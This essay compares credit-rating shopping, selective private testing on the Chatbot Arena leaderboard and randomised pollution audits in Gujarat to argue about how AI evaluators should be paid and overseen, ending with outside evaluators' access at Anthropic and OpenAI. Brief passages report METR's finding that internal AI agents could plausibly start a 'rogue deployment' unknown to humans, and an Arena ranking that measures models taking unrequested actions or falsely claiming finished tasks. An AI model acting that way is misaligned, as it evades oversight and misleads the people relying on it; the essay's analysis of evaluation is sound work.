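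A third large agency, Fitch, later took a substantial share of a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study the effects of competition. As competition from Fitch increased, the incumbents' ratings went up, but they corresponded less closely to the yields that investors demanded and predicted defaults less well. The loss of predictive power is the more telling result, because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer.

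The finding is disputed because Fitch did not enter industries at random and may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no sign that competition inflated ratings once they allowed for differences between industries. For government ratings, the effect of competition seems to depend on which agency is competing. According to *Does Competition Improve Sovereign Credit Rating Quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

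### Structured debt before the 2008 crisis

The most serious failures came in structured debt. A bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first, so the top one can be much safer than the average loan. Banks typically structured deals so that 70% to 85% of each was rated AAA. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool that may consist of tranches from other deals. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which it had once rated AAA.

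These products were hard to judge, and a few of the agencies' customers arranged most of them. In an SEC sample cited by Bolton and colleagues, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage deals, and 11 accounted for 92% of the CDOs built from subprime debt. An agency that offended one of these arrangers risked losing the fees from many deals.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for evidence of ratings shopping in 30,499 tranches. If an issuer had approached several agencies and used only the most lenient, the tranche would have a single rating and be more likely to be downgraded later. Among tranches of the same type and year of issue, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those with three, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3 points. Among AAA tranches,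 the difference was 13.8 points.

Before statistical controls, agencies had downgraded 13% of tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that the more complex products, which were more prone to rating mistakes, also needed more ratings. The conclusion that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded therefore depends on how well the controls capture complexity.

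They also describe an episode that is easier to interpret. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries would not fail together, which made it easier to get a high rating. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Fourteen of those deals had ratings from S&P alone.

Shopping cannot explain the whole collapse, since more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings. The agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers would default at once in a general downturn, and an agency can relax a rating to keep an issuer from going elsewhere. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) used data from one of the top agencies on 916 CDOs to compare its main model's output with the ratings it gave.

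The agency often departed from its model, usually in the issuer's favour. In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that the AAA share of a deal was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied, and that 84% of the adjustments were upward. The deals that did worst in the model got the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, the model implied a AAA share of 42.6% and the agency allowed 69.4%, while in the top fifth the agency changed almost nothing. Neither the experience of the CDO's manager nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments, and the deals with the largest ones had more downgrades later. Under the agency's own model and default standards, the AAA tranches would on average have earned a BBB, three grades lower.

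In a later paper, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Pure shopping would produce the opposite pattern. They think it more likely that agencies relaxed their standards to match a competitor, which they call catering. Their finding seems to conflict with Benmelech and Dlugosz's result on AAA tranches, but the two studies differ in what they measured. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs, most of them backed by housing debt, and counted downgrades early in the crisis instead of defaults. If catering was common, a second rating gave investors less reassurance than they paid for.

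### The argument from reputation

Defenders of the issuer-pays model argue that an agency's business depends on investors' confidence, so no single fee is worth risking it. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, a comparison of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, sets out this argument but adds that several studies have found higher ratings where issuers pay. White notes that issuers paid for more than three decades without a comparable disaster, and that ordinary corporate bonds had thousands of issuers, so none could do an agency much harm by leaving.

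An essay from stories.finance, *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, raises a different objection. From July 2007 to June 2009 almost nobody issued new subprime securities, so S&P had no fees to win by rating them favorably. Yet according to the essay, its ratings of existing subprime debt remained poor, so removing the incentive to inflate ratings does not by itself make an agency competent. The episode is a weak test of how payment affects ratings, however, because an agency that has rated thousands of securities too highly also has a motive to delay admitting it.

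The evidence on corporate bonds is consistent with much of this. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category after 1974, a small but real bias that reputation may have kept small. Reputation failed to limit bias where products were new, customers were few and defaults were still years away, as the model of Bolton and colleagues would predict.

### Debt that no agency rated

Compulsory ratings did not produce complete coverage. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 7.7% of tranches had no rating and 6.2% had only one. The unrated tranches were either equity tranches, which take the first losses, or senior tranches sold privately. An issuer has little to gain from a rating on the riskiest slice of a deal, and a private buyer may do its own research. These gaps are less worrying than they look because the buyers, who were mostly professionals, knew the tranches were unrated.

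Credit ratings also address only the chance or size of a loss from default. They leave out how far a security's price might fall in a panic and whether its holder could find a buyer. Many institutions learned in 2008 that these risks could ruin them before any payment was missed.

### Attempts at reform

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers would pay for a review upfront, whatever it concluded. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes an agency's reason to lie, since it is paid either way. The issuer can still collect several reports and publish the best, so Bolton and colleagues argue that agencies should have to disclose every rating an issuer requests. They add that an agency sure of its fee has less reason to invest in an accurate model, and that somebody would need to oversee its methods. Even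 compulsory disclosure would not cover an issuer who informally asks an agency what rating to expect and never requests one.

If investors paid for ratings again, the agencies' incentives would align with the interests of the people who rely on them. According to White, three of the smaller agencies recognised by the SEC were paid by investors in 2009. But the free-riding that may have ended the original model has become easier. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show that payment by investors is efficient if they can overcome free-riding, and that otherwise the market produces too little information.

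Unsolicited ratings would let an agency contradict an overly generous competitor, but Bolton and colleagues describe them as extremely rare. One obstacle in structured debt is that an outside agency cannot rate a pool of loans without data on them. An SEC rule that took effect in 2010 required arrangers to give other recognised agencies the same data they gave the agency they hired. Few unsolicited ratings followed. Access to the data did not give agencies a reason to spend money on ratings that no customer had ordered.

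In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency gave a new structured product its initial rating. A board would have assigned the agency instead, possibly by lottery or rotation. Agencies could not have won this business by being lenient, and an issuer who disliked the result could not have replaced it with another initial rating. Opponents worried that assignment would reward weak agencies as well as good ones, and that investors would read the board's choice as a government endorsement. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate.

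The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it did not create a system of random assignment. Jay Clayton, a later SEC chair, asked an advisory committee whether other payment models would serve investors better, American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reported. Two SEC committees were examining the question when the pandemic began, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). Bond markets have therefore never tried random assignment, though researchers have tested it in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

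Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. This addresses a different cause, the demand for ratings that regulation created. It doesn't change who pays for ratings, but fewer investors have to rely on ratings they don't trust.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI shares the conditions that made structured debt vulnerable to ratings shopping. A few developers account for most of the work on frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one of them loses a large part of its market. The products are complex and test results vary with the method, which gives developers a reason to seek another opinion. Developers also often control whether a report is published. Reuel and colleagues found that developers report most on the harms that threaten their reputation, which suggests that they also choose which subjects to report on.

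Unlike the rating agencies, an AI evaluator whose work nobody believes cannot survive on regulatory demand, because few laws yet require anyone to hold a certificate for an AI model. This safeguard will weaken if governments make certificates compulsory. However, the lack of a requirement also lets developers skip evaluation entirely, which companies selling bonds to banks and insurers could seldom do.

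The larger difference is that mistakes in credit ratings are easier to detect afterward than mistakes in AI evaluations. A default has a date and an amount, and thousands of bonds carry each grade, so researchers can compare grades with defaults years later. Becker and Milbourn found this way that ratings had become less informative. Many AI harms leave no such record. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model may never learn that a model was involved, and investigators may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's advice contributed to an attack. Catastrophic misuse may be so rare that good and careless evaluators have identical records for years.

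In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rater tells the truth when its fee is less than e × p × ρ, where p is the chance that events expose a false "good" rating. If a harmful AI system has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm that is traced back to it, even an evaluator with $10 million of future profit at stake has an expected loss of less than $10,000 from approving it. Reputation kept ratings inflation small in corporate bonds because investors eventually saw which raters had been wrong. AI evaluators' errors would have to be exposed in some other way, such as by having a second team repeat the test on the same version of the model.

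## Selective testing on a public chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Developers paid nothing to be ranked in its first years, so it is a useful comparison with the credit rating agencies.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, shown as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name doesn't help. Arena also chooses which two models to compare, so developers can't pick weak opponents.

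Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, and models that never met can still be ranked through opponents they share. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes that don't end in a tie.

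### Private variants before Llama 4

Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. The first published rules, from the research group that then ran the site (LMSYS, 2024), limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. This kept unavailable products off the leaderboard, but it also meant that if a developer tested several variants and released one, nobody else saw the other variants' scores.

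*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers used this option. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model less often than its rivals. Their records cover two million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

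Most of these records came from Arena, which removes private tests from the data it publishes. To find the private variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had built them. If a model consistently named one company, they attributed it to that company. The counts are approximate because models can name the wrong company.

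"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus another 16 on the separate leaderboard for vision models. It attributed ten on the main leaderboard to Google and one to the startup Reka, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta was preparing a major release at the time, so a different company might have had the most variants in another three-month period.

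Meta then entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters. The Arena team added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Entering a customised version was more serious than choosing the best of several scores, because the published score belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

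Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. One Google model and one OpenAI model each peaked at 34% of the comparisons that Singh and colleagues collected in a day, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. These peaks overstate the usual difference because the daily samples were small (100 to about 150 comparisons), a company with many models has more chances of a high peak, and OpenAI's peak came the day after it released GPT-4.5. Over the longer period, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

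Each comparison gives the developer a real user's prompt, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they included. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model as judge. The version trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed, so the model seems to have learned to suit Arena's users without becoming more knowledgeable. No human voters took part, as Arena later objected, so the gain on the live site could be smaller.

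### How much selective testing can raise a score

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, as it does with bond ratings, but Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much. They ran two experiments on Arena's live site in March 2025. In one, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. In the other, they entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. Their other estimates come from a simulation and a formula. Arena published a point-by-point reply with its own simulation.

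| Evidence | Variants | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Live test by Singh and colleagues, identical copies | 2 | 17 (1069 and 1052) |
| Live test by Singh and colleagues, different versions | 2 | 38 (1097 and 1059) |
| Simulation by Singh and colleagues, different versions | 20 | About 50 |
| Formula from Singh and colleagues, identical copies | 50 | About 18 |
| Simulation by Arena, identical copies | 50 | About 11 |

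The live figures are differences between two entries, while the others are average gains from keeping the best score. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies. Arena replied, correctly, that this difference was ordinary noise because the copies' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. A developer who keeps the better score still takes advantage of that noise, but a single pair isn't enough to estimate the average benefit. With margins that wide, keeping the better of two identical entries would add only about 6 points on average.

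Arena had a stronger objection to the simulation, which originally showed a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out Arena's technical objections, points out that the original simulation only drew scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen. The revised simulation generates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, but its result still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ in true quality. Arena argues in the note that if the variants do differ, a benchmark is supposed to help a developer find the best one.

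The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone raises the best score. The formula from Singh and colleagues gives 18 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but it is an approximation that overestimates the gain. An exact calculation gives about 14, close to Arena's 11. Most of the 50-point gain in the simulation must therefore come from real differences between variants.

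Arena is right that a better variant deserves a higher score, as long as the developer releases that variant, but "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. A company that uses votes to choose among 27 variants will probably release one that suits those voters unusually well, which will make a competitor that enters a single model look worse. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two model families ranked higher because only its developer could test several variants. Readers can't adjust for this unless they know how many variants each developer tested.

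### The reply and the new rules

Some of the other disagreements were about definitions. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its statistics, whereas the study had reported 8.8%, counting only fully open-source models. In the revised study, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and other open-weight models for 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that its earlier rules were unclear about this. Small laboratories would have gained little from the policy if they didn't know about it or had only one model to enter.

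Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. TechCrunch reported that Arena rejected these suggestions and saw no sense in showing scores for pre-release models. It offered a narrower change. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

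Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026 and apply this idea more widely. After release, any model that was tested anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes, however many variants its developer tried. The rules don't include a vote threshold. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

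Arena can also list a model up to two weeks before its general release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can test that version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. At the time of Singh and colleagues' study, it officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons.

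Private testing has changed much less. Developers can still test multiple variants without a fixed limit, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. New votes correct for a lucky score, but they don't undo the advantage of choosing a variant to suit Arena's voters. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. Its rules allow unreleased models in up to 80% of comparisons.

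Singh and colleagues also suggested that developers disclose how many private variants they tested before each release. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it would help readers interpret a score without revealing how the abandoned variants performed.

### Selective disclosure without a fee

According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Arena had no revenue before it became a company in April 2025, so Meta did not pay for its tests before Llama 4. Arena did have some support from companies it ranked, and its founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), acknowledges Google and Microsoft, among others. Arena also needed developers' models to attract visitors, and developers wanted those visitors' prompts and votes.

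Developers could disclose results selectively because they could test repeatedly and keep the poor scores private. Nobody had to buy a good score, and no voter had to be dishonest. An issuer shopping for a bond rating needs a second agency, but an AI developer can change its model and go back to the same evaluator. A rule requiring publication of every result would have prevented selective disclosure, but changing how Arena was paid would not have.

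Arena has since become a large business. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses based on the site's votes. The service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported.

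Sacra notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively developers test and release models. This means a strict limit on private variants could now cost Arena money. There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores, and selling higher scores would be hard while votes remain blind. Arena also publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect the rules, such as how many variants developers can test and how often their models appear.

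### What a preference vote leaves untested

Visitors vote for the answer they like, but they may not know whether it is correct. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious of the leaderboard partly because small models with little world knowledge sometimes ranked near the top. Willison observes that answers also tend to do better when they use bulleted lists or are a particular length.

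The visitors' interests also shape the results. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. At the time of their study, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so it could not test how well a model handled a long contract or report.

Votes are an even weaker guide to harm. A visitor who asks for help with a cyberattack may well prefer the model that provides it. A single comparison also cannot show that a model treats job applicants differently by race, because testing for this requires many prompts that are identical except for the applicant's race. Arena therefore produces much evidence about how pleasant a model is to use, which customers can partly judge for themselves, and very little about harm to other people.

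In October 2026 Arena added a ranking for alignment, meaning how well models behave as people intend. It measures whether a model takes actions the user didn't ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the preliminary list, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. These faults are more serious than an unappealing answer, but most mainly affect the user. The ranking does not measure misuse of models to harm others or unequal treatment of social groups.

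## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and other ways to choose and pay an auditor

A regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has stopped letting polluting factories choose their auditors, whereas bond issuers still choose who rates their debt. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this change in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

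### How factories hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

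Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no report risked closure. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, about $480, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed them up.

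### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

At the reformed plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, so the plant had no fee to withhold.

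Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew these back-checks could happen but not when.

In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

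Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. This let the researchers compare how often auditors filed false readings under each system.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

The old reports badly understated dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Auditors had apparently been writing down figures that would pass without attracting attention.

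Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of dust readings at reformed plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine auditing firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired them itself, so better auditors moving to the reformed plants can't explain the improvement.

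About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the overall reduction at 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

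The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and most of them remained over the limit. More accurate reports probably changed behaviour mainly at these plants because they were the most likely to face a heavy penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when its pollution was over ten times the limit.

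Changing how auditors were paid also did little to get plants audited if they could get away without it. In the first year, 30% of the plants under the reform and 26% of the others filed no report, and the difference in the second year was too small to rule out chance. Some of these plants disputed that the rule applied to them, and others had closed or took the risk of not filing.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

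### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks all began together at the same plants, and the sample was too small to test them separately.

Pay for accuracy started a year after the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay began. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it began at every reformed plant at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also be responsible.

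Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. With back-checks alone, plants can still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work. The argument is plausible, but testing it would take an experiment that introduced the changes one at a time.

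### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court did not approve it until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required checks on auditors' work. But according to 3ie, officials in 2019 were still examining the reports, and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. Gujarat had dropped the part of the tested reform most likely to catch a lazy or bribed auditor, so the experiment's results may not apply to the system it adopted.

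Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but made no changes. Neither state already had third-party auditors to assign, and both continued to let plants certify their own compliance.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which call for auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Two other clauses mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how far random assignment extends. The rules also make it misconduct for an auditor to disclose confidential information about a project without permission, which limits what the public can learn. By June 2026 the environment minister was promoting the audits as mandatory for industry, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). Policy Circle's *Environment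 Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence will also require pooled payment and rotation of auditors. It adds that nearly a fifth of posts at the national pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025, so the regulator may lack the staff to act on the reports.

### Who pays for factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditing firms to inspect their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the study could compare results for the same factory under different conditions.

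Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, a drop from 6.5 to 5.9 on average. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven extra training courses their best-trained member had taken. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.

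The study was observational, and nobody repeated the inspections, so a higher count could mean a stricter team instead of a more accurate one. But the brands nearly always decided who paid, and according to interviews, a factory's record did not influence the decision. This makes it less likely that the cleaner factories were the ones that paid.

The effect of payment looks small compared with the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. The effect may be small because the brands kept control of the audits even when factories paid for them. If so, the power to choose and dismiss an auditor may matter more than who pays.

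### Payment designs for AI

Developers currently often pay their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for this arrangement, including disclosure of evaluators' financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable evaluation, and waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers. The main alternatives to payment by the developer differ in who gains influence and what goes untested.

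| Design | Who gains influence | Main cost | Likely coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy paid into a pool | The pool's managers | Developers' contributions and administration | Developers beyond the levy's reach, unless the pool tests them too |
| Assignment by a regulator or by lot | Whoever decides which evaluators qualify | Time for each new evaluator to learn the system | Subjects with one competent evaluator or none |
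| Public provision | The government of the day | Taxes | Subjects the government neglects, perhaps including its own use of AI |
| Donor funding | Donors | Grants, which can end abruptly | Subjects that interest no donor; closed systems |
| User subscription | Large customers | Subscriptions, with many users not paying | Harm to people who aren't customers |

A levy would not have to be large. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest level of assurance implies that yearly audits of ten developers would cost $3 million to $6 million. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer that can stop contributing keeps some of the power of a paying client. The managers of a pool could also pay for work that no developer would commission, such as a study of data labellers' working conditions or tests of a foreign open-weight model. Gujarat's experiment is only indirect evidence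 for a levy, because its pool held money raised for research and the plants paid nothing into it.

An evaluator paid from a pool earns more for less work if the fee is the same for a thorough test and a superficial one, so a pool needs something like Gujarat's back-checks. A second team could repeat a sample of tests on the same version of a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies, and this body could organise the repeat tests. Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy, because the engineering colleges measured the same chemicals with the same procedures as the auditors, whereas two honest AI teams can get different results by prompting a model differently. A bonus for matching the second team might only encourage evaluators to use the most predictable methods.

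Random assignment addresses rating shopping. If a single rater were chosen by lot, the bond in the earlier example would get its true score of 50 on average, instead of 55. A developer could still privately test many variants first, as Meta did on Arena, unless the rules also covered those tests.

A lottery needs several competent evaluators to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 auditing firms were working there, and they offered to do more audits than the plants under the reform needed. If only one organisation can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a lottery limited to competent organisations will always pick that one. If a regulator admits four organisations and only one is competent, three draws in four will produce a poor evaluation. In such fields it would make more sense to appoint the competent evaluator openly, spend money on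 training others, and introduce a lottery once several are competent.

Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as evaluators of frontier developers probably do. But Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to the same factory. A developer could keep the same evaluation organization for a few years while the individuals on the team change.

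A public evaluator does not depend on developers for income, and a government can pass a law that compels them to give it access. But its budget may be small. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could buy 25 to 50 audits at the lowest level with its entire $15 million budget, or five audits with continuous access at $3 million each. Political priorities also affect what a public body examines, as the center's series of reports on Chinese models suggests.

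Donors can pay for tests that have no customer, but a donor who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest. Evaluators that rely on donations would still depend on developers for access.

Subscriptions would face the copying problem that may have ended investor-paid bond ratings. Factory audits suggest a more promising approach, in which a large buyer requires an audit as a condition of purchase and pays for it. Brands pay for inspections of suppliers' working conditions, even though these don't affect the quality of a shirt, because a scandal at a supplier damages the brands too. After a building collapse in Bangladesh killed 1,100 factory workers, critics focused on the retailers that had bought from factories in the building. Many of these retailers agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety improvements.

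A bank or hospital might similarly pay to protect strangers from an AI system if the public would blame the institution for the harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into procurement. This would do little for people who use a companion chatbot at home, since no single customer spends enough to demand an audit.

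## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, with some access to internal models, records and staff. But the companies still control much of what the evaluators see and what the public learns.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor has limited time and accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more internal material and checks more of the statements against it. The top two levels require continuous access, and AAL-4 is meant to produce reliable conclusions even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

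The most thorough outside tests at the time reached roughly AAL-1, and many others fell short of it. To learn how a company monitored the models its own staff used, evaluators usually had to rely on what the company told them.

### METR's access before September

METR, which studies the abilities and risks of frontier models, got more access than most outside evaluators. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

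Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. That conclusion depends on how companies use and monitor their internal models, so a test of a publicly released model could not have supported it.

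In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

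The terms were stricter when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew to be cautious, but they couldn't know whether the approval requirement had kept any information from them.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

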